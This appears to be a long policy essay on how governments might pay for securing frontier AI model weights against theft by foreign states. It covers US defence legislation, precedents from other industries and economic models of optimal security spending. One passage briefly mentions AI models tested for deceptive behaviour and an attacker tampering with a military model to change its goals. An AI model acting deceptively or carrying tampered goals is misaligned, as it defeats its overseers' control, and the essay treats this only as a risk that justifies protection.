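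The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which attackers want most. Their protection must be similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. That seems closer to SL4 or SL5 than to an ordinary CMMC certificate. Congress did not say which attackers the protection must stop, so the department has wide discretion over what "similar" means.

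Section 1513 does not cover every model worth protecting. It places no duties on a developer that sells nothing to the department. A supplier usually does not have to protect an unreleased model the department has not acquired, even though a model like Anthropic's "Model 2" may be the one a foreign state would most like to steal. Section 1513 might cover such a model if the company had used it to build a system the department bought.

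### Costs, benefits and deadlines

Congress required the department to weigh costs against benefits before imposing these rules. The secretary must consider the effects on the department, national security and American technological leadership, and specifically weigh slower AI development against lower security risks. Where feasible, the department must also be transparent about the trade-offs between competing requirements.

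This instruction is sensible, given how much SL5 could slow research, but officials following it would count harm to the public, such as criminals' attacks on hospitals, only if they treated that harm as a matter of national security. They could therefore settle on less security than would be best for everyone.

The law does not specify who pays. The department's implementation plan must identify the resources needed and "funding mechanisms", which allows for public money but does not provide any. If the department adds no funding, companies will have to recover the cost through their prices, and a $200 million contract would cover little of it, as the example above shows.

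Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Crowell & Moring note that it asked only for a plan with its own timetable and for a progress update by 16 June 2026. The update goes to congressional committees, and the law does not require the department to publish it. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and reached contracts only in November 2025, almost six years later. If the AI rules take as long, they will arrive in late 2031, well after the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5.

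The suspension of CMMC could cause further delay. Congress told the department to build the AI framework onto its existing schemes as far as possible, and named CMMC as one of them. Less than a month after the progress update was due, the department halted CMMC's outside certification. It can still write security requirements for AI contracts, but it has to decide who will check that contractors meet them while it reconsiders how to check its other contractors.

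Section 6601 of the same act could help in the meantime. It directs the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* requires the NSA to identify the parts of AI development that would most help an adversary who gained access to them. The guidance can be useful to developers without defence contracts, but they don't have to follow it. Lawfare contrasts it with the standards under section 1513, which will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts.

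Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists both sections among those most likely to speed up progress on AI security. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that an attacker could tamper with a military model to change its goals. This risk is a good reason for the department to pay to protect the models it uses, regardless of how the companies' other models are protected.

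### The bills of 2026

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) put forward a bill on AI contractors' security. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The department would have 180 days to write the rules.

These companies would have to tell the department about their security practices and who has access to model weights. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of realising its importance. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

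This would be stricter than California's law, which requires companies to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. It would also give the department more current information than a certificate issued every three years. However, the bill makes reporting mandatory but its guidance voluntary, so a company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting poor security. Officials would then have to use their buying power to demand improvements.

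The reporting should be cheap for companies of this size, so there is little case for subsidising it. Coverage is a harder problem, because a developer without a large defence deal would fall outside the rules even though its weights might be just as dangerous if stolen.

Congress has been considering similar measures for the 2027 defence act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has a section on insider-threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, a subject close to that of the October bill. In the House, Ronny Jackson of Texas offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives), which would have the department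 issue voluntary guidance on espionage and insiders within 180 days.

The House committee's version would also create a programme to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a programme of this kind that would accept reports from contractors' staff as well as officials. The reports would cover exploitable weaknesses and cases where an AI system operated outside its approved limits. They could reveal tampering, but they are less likely to reveal a theft that left the model working normally.

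Two sections of the Senate committee's bill come closer to public funding. One provides for grants to help small businesses and new entrants with CMMC assessments. This would address the main complaint about certification while keeping outside checks, though it would do little for a company the size of OpenAI. The other concerns prototypes of secure AI data centres, a step Nevo wants the government to take before paying for full-scale ones.

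Both sections will become law only if the two chambers pass a final version that includes them. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December. It includes a pilot of automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. Such tools typically find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can access it. They could help the department notice a forgotten copy of a model, but would not stop a determined spy from taking one.

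## How other industries' security has been paid for

A defence contract pays for security roughly in proportion to what the government buys, so it would pay for very little at a company like Anthropic. The US government has used other arrangements for companies that sell it little or nothing, including rural phone companies, electricity suppliers, and nuclear and chemical plants. It also has tools for building up industries it considers vital to defence.

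### Repaying companies for replacing equipment

Many small American phone companies bought network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. US officials came to fear that China could use the equipment to spy on calls or shut networks down. Congress therefore told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to repay companies for removing, destroying and replacing the equipment. Of the arrangements in other industries, this "rip and replace" programme is the closest to a direct security subsidy.

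Congress voted $1.9 billion for the FCC's reimbursement program in December 2020. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion, which is $3.08 billion more than Congress had voted. The FCC at first gave companies only about 39.5 per cent of their approved costs (Krishnan, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*, 2026).

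The shortage delayed the work. In October 2023 the FCC extended the deadlines of several companies that could not finish the work without full funding, and it warned that insecure equipment would stay in American networks for longer. In 64 per cent of the progress updates sent to the FCC in April 2024, companies still cited lack of money as an obstacle. In December 2024, four years after the original vote, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which allowed it to cover all the approved costs of companies with up to two million customers.

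These smaller companies had certified 13 of their 126 projects as complete by December 2025, according to the FCC, and 53 by June 2026. The money probably helped, as did a May 2026 deadline. Most of the unfinished projects received extensions. Companies also blamed late deliveries, labour shortages and bad weather for delays, so full funding alone would not have made the programme fast.

The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from an auction of radio frequencies, which had raised $3.572 billion in June. Stan (2026), in *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B*, explains that Congress chose the auction instead of voting more money. Taxpayers still bore the cost of the programme, because the public owned the frequencies and the Treasury would normally have kept the proceeds. The winning bidders received valuable licences in return for their money.

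The FCC tried to avoid paying for things the companies would have bought anyway. It compared claims with a catalogue of typical prices, checked invoices, and asked whether the new equipment did more than the old. By late May 2026 it had received 57,743 claims. A company that breaks the rules and does not correct the violation must repay everything, but smaller failings can cost much less. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that one provider paid $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment.

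An AI version would work best for parts that officials can identify and price, such as network switches from a supplier they no longer trust. It would work badly for SL5 as a whole, because the eight layers of defence have no standard prices and much of the cost is staff and lost time. The fairness argument is also weaker, because AI developers know about the threat before they build their data centres, whereas many phone companies bought their equipment before the government told them to remove it.

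Partial funding would also be a particular problem for AI. A developer that received 39.5 per cent of the cost of SL5 might build the shielded rooms but put off replacing its chips, and a state attacker would then target the chips. A government that cannot fund all of SL5 would do better to fund something that is useful without the rest, such as a chip design.

### Charging customers

American electricity companies must meet binding security standards, and their customers pay much of the cost. For years the standards were voluntary. An industry group wrote them, but some companies did not follow them fully, as Mitch and colleagues recount. In 2005, after a series of blackouts, Congress gave the group power to penalise companies that broke the rules. Many companies that carry electricity charge regulated prices, which cover their reasonable costs plus a return on their investment, so they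 can pass the cost of complying on to customers.

In 2021 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to reward electric utilities for voluntary spending on cybersecurity beyond what the standards required. FERC, which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, did so in Order 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023).

Suppose a company spends $3 million on monitoring its network. Normally it would recover that amount from its customers without profit. Under the order, it can treat the expense as an investment, recover it over up to five years, and earn a return on whatever it has not yet recovered. With a 10 per cent return and equal yearly instalments over the full five years, it would collect an extra $900,000, part of which only compensates it for waiting for its money.

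FERC tried to reward only additional security spending. According to its *Cybersecurity Incentives*, the spending must materially improve security, and no law or standard may already require it. The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also excludes ongoing expenses that began more than three months before the application. The reward ends if the measure becomes mandatory.

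No company had applied for FERC's cybersecurity incentives by September 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm thinks the sums were too small to justify the effort, since most eligible projects cost only a few million dollars and an objector could force the applicant into expensive legal proceedings. FERC had also approved only two kinds of spending in advance, and it excluded companies that sell power at market prices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Authorizes Targeted Utility Incentive Rate Options for Advanced Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) reports that FERC had originally proposed an additional two percentage points of return, but dropped the idea because it thought the basic incentive was enough.

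Strict rules on additionality stop companies from claiming for ordinary spending, but the paperwork may also deter companies that would have done something new. A frontier developer has more lawyers to handle the paperwork than a small electricity company does, but it would still ignore a reward of $900,000 for measures that slowed its research.

AI developers set their own prices, so they do not need a regulator's permission to charge customers for security, but competition stops them. If OpenAI alone raised its prices to pay for SL5, some customers would switch to Anthropic or Google. If a mandate applied to all three, they could raise prices together. At Anthropic's recent sales, a $30 billion programme spread over three years would require a price increase of about 15 per cent, assuming customers bought as much as before. But some would probably switch to cheap Chinese open-weight models.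 The advantage of charging customers over a subsidy is that the people who use frontier models would pay to protect those models.

### Dividing the duty between company and state

Nuclear plants have the clearest legal division between the company's duty and the state's. Under section 50.13 of the US licensing rules (NRC, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, 1967), a plant's owner need not design it to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States". The rule dates from a dispute over reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, where an opponent argued that the owner should have to protect them against an attack by nearby Cuba. The regulator disagreed, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

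Nuclear plant owners still pay for a great deal of protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", the most severe attack that a plant's own guards must be able to repel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012), the NRC toughened this standard in 2007 by assuming that attackers might form several teams and come from different directions. The NRC must also test each plant with a mock armed assault at least once every three years. Some owners recover these costs through regulated electricity prices, while those that sell at market prices may have to accept lower profits.

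The division of responsibility under Section 50.13 resembles the idea that AI companies should pay for protection up to SL3 and the government for anything beyond it. The rule is a useful precedent for the companies' share but much less useful for the government's. It relieves a nuclear plant's owner of a duty without requiring any agency to spend money on protecting the plant, and the country relies on its ordinary armed forces instead.

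That may be good enough for reactors, because a foreign state that bombed one would be starting a war and could expect retaliation. But armed forces do little to deter the theft of a model, since states spy on one another constantly in peacetime and the victim may never notice. A version of section 50.13 for AI could therefore leave nobody responsible for stopping the Chinese intelligence services. It would make sense only if the same law gave an agency the duty and the money to stop them.

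The division of responsibility between government and company can also change. In 2007, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threat that nuclear plants must defend against, it left active defence against hijacked aircraft to the military and other agencies. Two years later, it required designers of new reactors to assess how their buildings would withstand the impact of a large airliner. Companies thus became responsible for limiting the damage from an attack that the government was still responsible for stopping. Responsibility for AI security could be divided similarly, with the government tracking foreign spies and developers limiting how much an intruder could copy.

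In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening its security rules in response to an executive order from President Trump. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes, which also cover matters such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warns that owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police.

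The estimated savings are at most about $52 million a year, or less than $1 million for each of the country's roughly 55 plants. A plant that dismissed 100 guards costing $100,000 a year each would save $10 million a year. The NRC therefore seems either not to expect many owners to dismiss their guards or not to have counted the savings. It plans to publish the final rule in January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Owners paid for strong security while the rules required it, and the proposal will show how much they keep voluntarily.

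### A mandate without money

Some chemical plants hold substances that terrorists could release, or steal to make bombs. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of the sites that federal rules used to cover. The rules came into force in 2007, and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, later enforced them. They required companies to meet 18 security standards at their own expense. The standards described results, such as keeping intruders away from dangerous chemicals, and let each company decide how to achieve them.

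Letting companies choose the method helped them find cheap solutions, and an AI mandate could do the same. But the regulator still has to keep up with the threat. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. Guidance for AI would need updating more than once a year.

The law behind the rules was temporary. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted almost unanimously to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the law expired. CISA could no longer inspect the plants or enforce the standards, and RAND reported in 2025 that the agency still lacked the power to do so.

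Companies that had bought fences and cameras still had them, and some customers and insurers expect good security anyway. But the companies could no longer have the names of staff and visitors checked against the government's list of suspected terrorists, a service that only the government could provide. If a future AI law combined a mandate with government vetting and attack tests, Congress should make those services permanent, even if it wanted to review the mandate every few years.

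A subsidy can lapse too. Congress would have to keep funding an AI security programme, and the FCC's experience shows how long a funding shortage can last. A mandate, by contrast, needs only enough money to pay the inspectors. The NRC charges nuclear plants fees that cover most of its budget, and an AI regulator could do the same.

### Payments under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. Title III also lets the government help companies expand production by making loans, guaranteeing bank loans, installing equipment in private factories, or promising to buy what a factory produces. The president must normally find that the product is essential to national defence and that American industry would not supply it in time without help.

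In November 2023, the Defense Department awarded $46.2 million to GreenSource Fabrication in New Hampshire to expand its production of advanced circuit boards. Most of the world's circuit boards come from Asia, and the department wanted a supplier it could trust. The award covered the government's share of the cost, and the company had to deliver the extra capacity.

Title III would suit the tamper-resistant chips that SL5 requires. A government promise to buy the first 50,000 would remove much of the chip maker's risk, and it might cost the government little if AI companies bought them all. Title III is much less suited to a developer's guards and staff vetting, because the law is about productive capacity and those are running costs. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that later published Nevo's plan, suggested using Title III loans to speed up AI data centres and requiring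 better security in return.

Officials can stretch the purpose of this money. In March 2020 Congress added $1 billion to the Title III fund to respond to COVID-19. The Pentagon spent $133 million on increasing the production of medical masks, but the *Washington Post* reported that September that most of the money had gone to defence contractors for things such as jet engine parts and body armour. The department said it was also keeping essential suppliers in business during the pandemic, a reasonable aim but not what most people thought the money was for. "AI security" is at least as flexible a label as "COVID-19 response", and a company could easily apply it to a data centre it already planned to build.

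The Defense Production Act's powers to compel companies, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026, apply whether or not a company takes a Title III payment. But a developer might still reasonably worry about sharing detailed plans with officials who could use those powers.

### State-owned sites run by contractors

Nevo wants the government to own secure AI data centres and let private partners help to run them. The Energy Department already has contractors running 16 of its 17 national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell, for instance, runs Sandia National Laboratories. The government owns the buildings and equipment, reimburses the contractors' costs and pays them a fee.

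A laboratory works mainly for the government, so it makes sense for taxpayers to pay for its guards. An AI developer would want to use a state-owned site for its own business, so the Army's ammunition plants are a closer precedent. The Army owns the Lake City plant in Missouri, and the private company that runs it makes rifle ammunition there for soldiers and civilians. Commercial work keeps the machines and staff busy in peacetime and spreads the plant's fixed costs, but it has drawn criticism because some of the ammunition has been used in crimes. A secure AI site could likewise earn money from a developer while reserving capacity for the government in an emergency, but the public would be associated with whatever the developer did there.

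State ownership does not guarantee good security. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the government stores highly enriched uranium. The government had been paying for some of the most expensive physical protection in the country, with contractors guarding the site, but cameras and alarms were not working properly. A state-owned AI site would need outside inspection as much as a private one.

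Some AI companies already work with the national laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to build AI models with industry. The money is for science, and security at Los Alamos does not protect the copies of the weights OpenAI keeps elsewhere.

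CSIS, a Washington think tank, also sees new risks in these partnerships. Classified nuclear systems are on closed networks, but much of the laboratories' other work is on less restricted ones. A hacker looking only for an AI company's secrets might find information related to nuclear weapons, and the United States might mistake the theft for preparations for an attack on its arsenal. The risk of such a mistake could deter some spies, but it could also make an ordinary case of industrial espionage far more dangerous. This is a reason to keep a site for commercial models away from the weapons laboratories.

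### Government shares

The US government has recently bought stakes in companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, for a stake that could make it the largest shareholder. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for magnet metals for ten years, because Chinese producers had repeatedly pushed the market price below what an American mine needed to stay in business. The following month the Commerce Department took nearly 10 per cent of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, of which $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the government.

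Buying shares in a developer gives taxpayers a chance of getting their money back, which a grant does not. But it is a poor way to pay for AI security. The developer could spend the money on training models unless the deal said otherwise. Developers can also raise money from private investors, and selling shares to the government gives them no new reason to spend money on protecting other people.

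Owning shares in a developer could weaken a government's motive to require SL5. Suppose SL5 would cost the developer $20 billion more than it saved. A government that owned 10 per cent would lose $2 billion on its shares by requiring it. The wider benefits might still be much larger, but the officials who managed the investment would have an argument against the rule. They would also have a reason to favour that developer over its competitors when awarding contracts or inspecting security.

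In June 2026 a Senate defence panel responded to some of these dangers by proposing limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, a board to oversee them and regular briefings for Congress, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). The proposals would take effect only as part of a final defence act. They would make the investments easier to supervise, but a board that checks whether a deal is sound might not check whether it makes AI models harder to steal.

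The minimum price is the more useful part of the MP Materials deal. It protects against one risk, that a foreign competitor will make the investment worthless, and leaves the rest of the business to the company. A government could similarly guarantee a price for secure AI chips without owning part of the manufacturer.

### Land and permits in return for security

AI developers have too few sites where they can get enough electricity and quick permission to build. The government can help with both at little cost to its budget, so it could offer that help in exchange for better security.

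On 14 January 2025, in the last week of his term, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites for large AI data centres. Companies would lease the land and pay the full cost of building and running the data centres. To use the sites, they would also have to follow standards for protecting the site, its equipment and any model weights there, and help the government assess the security implications of the models they developed there.

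President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any data centre could open under it. He replaced it with an order to speed up data centre permits, which offers federal land, shorter environmental reviews and possible loans, grants and tax incentives to projects that invest at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The new order does not require developers to protect model weights, as the revoked one did, though agencies can still write security terms into individual leases. On 24 July, the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

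In March 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, urged the administration to create "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts in exchange for security commitments from companies. It suggested starting from existing standards, including the top level of CMMC, but acknowledged that these would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. The government would therefore also help with design, vetting and testing. Separately, the think tank proposed that the Defense Department build a pilot cluster at SL4, a security level that it said no AI training data centre had reached.

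A trade of this kind could pay for a lot of security. If a data centre will earn its owner $4 billion a year, and federal help would get it running nine months sooner, the owner should be willing to spend up to $3 billion on extra protection. The company would pay for the security, and the public would provide land and officials' time and perhaps bear some environmental damage. Competition between American developers would make them more willing to accept the trade, because none of them would want to open nine months late.

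But once the government offers faster permits to everyone, a developer has no reason to accept SL4 in exchange for them. Trump's order gave away much of the bargaining power that Biden's order had tried to use. Federal land still gives the government some leverage, although a company that dislikes the terms can build on private land in Texas. A lease also covers only one site. The developer could protect its weights there and keep a second copy at a cheaper, less secure site, unless the lease required equal protection for every copy of any model trained on the leased site.

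### What is in use today, and how the tools compare

The programmes for phone companies, electricity suppliers, nuclear plants and chemical works do not cover AI developers. None of the newer payments and investments described above was for protecting a developer's model weights either. The Intel deal comes closest, since secure chips are part of what SL5 needs, but that money was for making chips for the government. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings the national laboratories and AI companies together to speed up science, and told the Energy Department to set security standards for outside partners. Those standards are mainly meant to protect the government's data and systems. To protect their own models, developers currently seem to get free services, such as the NSA's, and little or no public money.

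The table gives rough judgements of how each tool would work if the government used it to bring frontier developers to SL4 or SL5.

| Tool | Additionality | Speed | State control | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment for replacing equipment | High for equipment that still works | Slow | Moderate: price checks and audits | Taxpayers |
| Recovery from customers | High on paper, but utilities did not apply | Fast if prices can rise | Low without a regulator | Customers |
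| Legal split of duty | None above the line unless the state acts | Fast to write | Low | Company below the line, taxpayers above it |
| Unfunded mandate | High if someone enforces it | Years to write and enforce | High while the law lasts | Companies and their customers |
| Title III payments | High for new hardware, low for planned buildings | Months to award, years to deliver | Moderate | Taxpayers, less any sales or repayments |
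| State-owned sites | High for the protection, low for the computing | Years | Very high | Taxpayers, less any rent |
| Government shares | Low unless the deal specifies security | Months | Potentially high | Taxpayers, who may also profit |
| Land and permits | High if the terms go beyond existing plans | Fast for permits, years for buildings | Moderate, and only at the site | Mostly the company, partly neighbours |

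Tools that put most of the cost on the company tend to need pressure from a law or from something the company badly wants. Tools that use public money need a clear product, because it is much easier for officials to check that a factory is making tamper-resistant chips than that a developer has become harder to steal from. For this reason, Title III payments for the chips and secure leases for the buildings would work well together. The government would take on the risk that private companies avoid, and developers would pay to protect their own models.

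The form of a promise also affects whether it survives a change of government. Biden's order lasted six months because the next president could cancel it with a signature. If a developer had already signed a lease with security terms, those terms would have bound both sides until they agreed to change them.

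## How much security is enough

A lease, law or subsidy for AI security needs a target, which RAND's levels do not provide. In principle, the target could be the social optimum, where the last dollar spent on security prevents exactly a dollar of harm to society as a whole. Economists have a simple model for finding it. Nobody knows the right figures to put into the model for AI, but it helps to show which figures matter and how much a mistake would cost.

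### The Gordon–Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect information such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The company spends z, and S(z) is the probability that an attack succeeds at that level of spending. The company's potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces S(z) by a little less than the dollar before, and that no amount of spending makes vulnerable information perfectly safe.

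The company wants to keep the sum of its spending and its expected loss, z + S(z)L, as low as possible. It should therefore keep spending until

−S′(z)L = 1

Here S′(z) is the rate at which the probability of a breach changes as spending rises. It is negative because spending reduces that probability, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. The left side is the expected loss that one more dollar of spending prevents, and the right side is that dollar.

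The model is best known for the rule of thumb that a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect without the extra security, which Gordon and Loeb proved for two broad families of S(z). *Investing in Cybersecurity* recounts that mathematicians later extended the rule to many other formulas, while other researchers found cases where it fails. The rule is a poor guide to AI budgets because it assumes that extra security has no fixed costs, whereas most of the cost of a shielded data centre is fixed. It is also only a ceiling, and the right amount may be far lower.

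In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the harm that a breach does to outsiders. If that external harm is E, society should stop where

−S′(z)(L + E) = 1

The company still stops spending where −S′(z)L = 1. Since L is smaller than L + E, it stops too early, and the shortfall grows with E.

Gordon and Loeb said their model was not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. In the model, a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, but most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. Applying the model to frontier AI therefore goes beyond its intended use and probably understates how much to spend on preventing disasters.

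### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a state is certain to attack a developer, and that the probability of theft is

S(z) = 0.5 / (2z + 1)

with z in billions of dollars. If the developer spends nothing, the attack has a 50 per cent chance of success. The first billion cuts that to 17 per cent and the second to 10 per cent, but the tenth cuts it only from 2.6 to 2.4 per cent. A theft would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $480 billion.

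With this formula, −S′(z) is 1/(2z + 1)². The company stops spending where 20/(2z + 1)² = 1, at about $1.7 billion and an 11 per cent risk. Society should stop where 500/(2z + 1)² = 1, at about $10.7 billion and a 2.2 per cent risk. The extra $8.9 billion of security prevents about $45 billion of expected harm.

At the optimum, the expected harm is still about $11 billion. Another billion dollars of security would prevent only about $0.9 billion of that, so it would not be worth buying.

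The optimum changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Optimal spending | Remaining risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $10.7 billion | 2.2% |
| 60% of the external harm would happen anyway by other routes | $6.8 billion | 3.4% |
| Each dollar of security also costs a dollar in lost progress | $7.4 billion | 3.2% |
| Both of these | $4.6 billion | 4.9% |
| External harm is a tenth as large | $3.6 billion | 6.1% |
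| External harm is ten times as large | $34.2 billion | 0.7% |

In every row the optimum is at least twice the $1.7 billion the company would choose, so the case for more security than companies want holds even under some quite sceptical assumptions. Under some of these assumptions, however, the very highest level of security is not justified.

With this formula, ten times as much external harm justifies only about three times as much spending. If officials estimated the total harm at $250 billion or $1 trillion when it was really $500 billion, the resulting error in the level of security would cost society only about $1.4 billion. Leaving the decision to the company would cost about $36 billion. A government that waits for a precise estimate of E may therefore lose more than one that acts on a rough guess.

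### Subsidy or mandate

A government could try to reach the optimum with a matching subsidy, paying a fixed share of whatever the company spends on security. At the optimum of $10.7 billion, the last dollar spent prevents a dollar of harm, but the company would bear only four cents of that harm (20/500). The company will spend that dollar only if it pays no more than four cents of it, so the subsidy would have to cover 96 per cent of the cost.

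The government would then pay about $10.3 billion and the company about $0.4 billion, which is less than the company would have spent on its own. A mandate would reach the same level of security with no subsidy but would leave the company about $7.2 billion worse off. The government could also offer the company a single payment of $7.2 billion for reaching the whole target. This conditional support would cost the government $3.1 billion less than matching, because the company would still pay for the security it wanted anyway. But inspectors would have to check that the company had reached the target, as they would under a mandate.

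Lost progress makes a subsidy even less effective. Suppose again that each dollar of security also costs the company a dollar in slower research. If the government paid for all the security, the company would still stop at $1.7 billion of security, because more would slow its research too much. To reach the optimum of $7.4 billion with a matching subsidy, the government would have to pay $1.92 for every dollar of security.

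These results do not apply to research, because new equipment changes the formula itself, so that each later dollar buys more protection.

### Levels that come in steps

The example assumes that a company can buy security a dollar at a time. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real purchases come in larger increments, but think a smooth curve is a reasonable approximation because companies can spread out the spending and sell equipment they no longer want. This argument is less convincing for SL5, because an isolated network is of little use while a second copy of the weights sits on an ordinary server, and a shielded building is hard to resell.

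It makes more sense to compare complete packages. These figures are again invented:

| Package | Cost | Chance of theft | Cost plus expected harm if theft does $500 billion of damage | The same if it does $212 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $2 billion | 12% | $62 billion | $27 billion |
| SL4 | $6 billion | 8% | $46 billion | $23 billion |
| SL5 | $30 billion | 2% | $40 billion | $34 billion |

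SL5 is the best level if the harm is $500 billion. If 60 per cent of the external harm would happen anyway, the total falls to $212 billion and SL4 is best. A company that counted only its own $20 billion of the harm would stop at SL3.

The first few billion dollars spent on SL5 could achieve almost nothing until the rest of SL5 was in place. A manager who judged each additional dollar separately might therefore never go beyond SL4. Paying for only part of SL5 could be the worst option.

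Some information is not worth protecting even if losing it would be costly. In the second family of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, very vulnerable information is so expensive to secure that a company should not try. With one set of numbers, a company with $400,000 at stake should spend money only if an attack's chance of success lies between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. Their example is a company's plan to sell one of its businesses when too many people already know about the plan. Training methods that hundreds of researchers discuss every day may also be too vulnerable to be worth securing, but model weights that a developer keeps in a few places are not.

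### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed, but an intelligence service chooses how hard to try. The economist Hal Varian briefly models both sides of this contest in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his model, the outcome depends on how much each side has at stake relative to the cost of its effort. If this ratio favors the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep the attacker away. Otherwise, the defender has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker does enough to keep it there.

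Suppose that effort costs both sides the same and that a stolen model would be worth $100 billion to a foreign state. A company that stands to lose $20 billion would then be the weaker party, while a government that counts the whole $500 billion loss would be the stronger one. Varian's sketch is too simple to predict the outcome of a real spying campaign, but it gives another reason not to base a model's level of security on the company's own stake.

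A state can also try more than once. RAND notes that its feasibility estimates are for a single operation, and that many attempts are more likely to produce a success. At the optimum in the worked example, each attempt has a 2.2 per cent chance of success. If the state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11 per cent, the same risk the company was willing to accept from a single attempt. The calculation should therefore use the chance of theft over an AI model's whole useful life.

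### When the weakest company sets the risk

Several developers often have models of similar ability, so a thief can steal from whichever developer is easiest to rob. Varian compares this situation to a city wall of uneven height, where the lowest point determines whether the defence holds. He calls it the weakest-link case and shows that the party with the least to gain from security, relative to its cost, sets the level of security for everyone.

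Suppose three developers have equivalent models and face the same S(z) as before. A theft from any of them would cost the first $5 billion, the second $20 billion and the third $50 billion, because a competitor would gain the ability they all sell. The first developer spends $0.6 billion on security, which leaves a 22 per cent risk of theft. The other two would otherwise spend $1.7 billion and $3 billion, but anything they spend above $0.6 billion is wasted while a thief can more easily steal an equivalent model from the first.

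The weakest-link case also makes security more expensive for society, because every developer has to pay for it. With $480 billion of external harm, each of the three developers should spend $6.3 billion, or $18.9 billion in total, which would leave a 3.7 per cent risk. A single developer with the same total harm would reach a lower risk for less money.

Companies can also fail to invest in security simply because they expect others not to. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) use the example of two airlines that transfer luggage to each other. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but not those arriving from the other airline, so some of the danger remains whatever it does.

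In their numerical example, a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. Without screening, an airline has a 20 per cent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a 10 per cent chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening reduces expected loss by 200, so it is worth buying. If the other does not, screening saves only 180, because a transferred bomb might destroy the plane anyway. The two stable outcomes are therefore that both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or that neither does and each expects to lose 280.

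A very small fine or subsidy can move the airlines to the better outcome. Anything just over 5 would make screening worthwhile for each airline, whatever the other did. A rule requiring both to screen would also leave both better off. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther use a later, more general model to show how to find the smallest group whose investment would lead everyone else to invest, and that it is also the cheapest such group to persuade.

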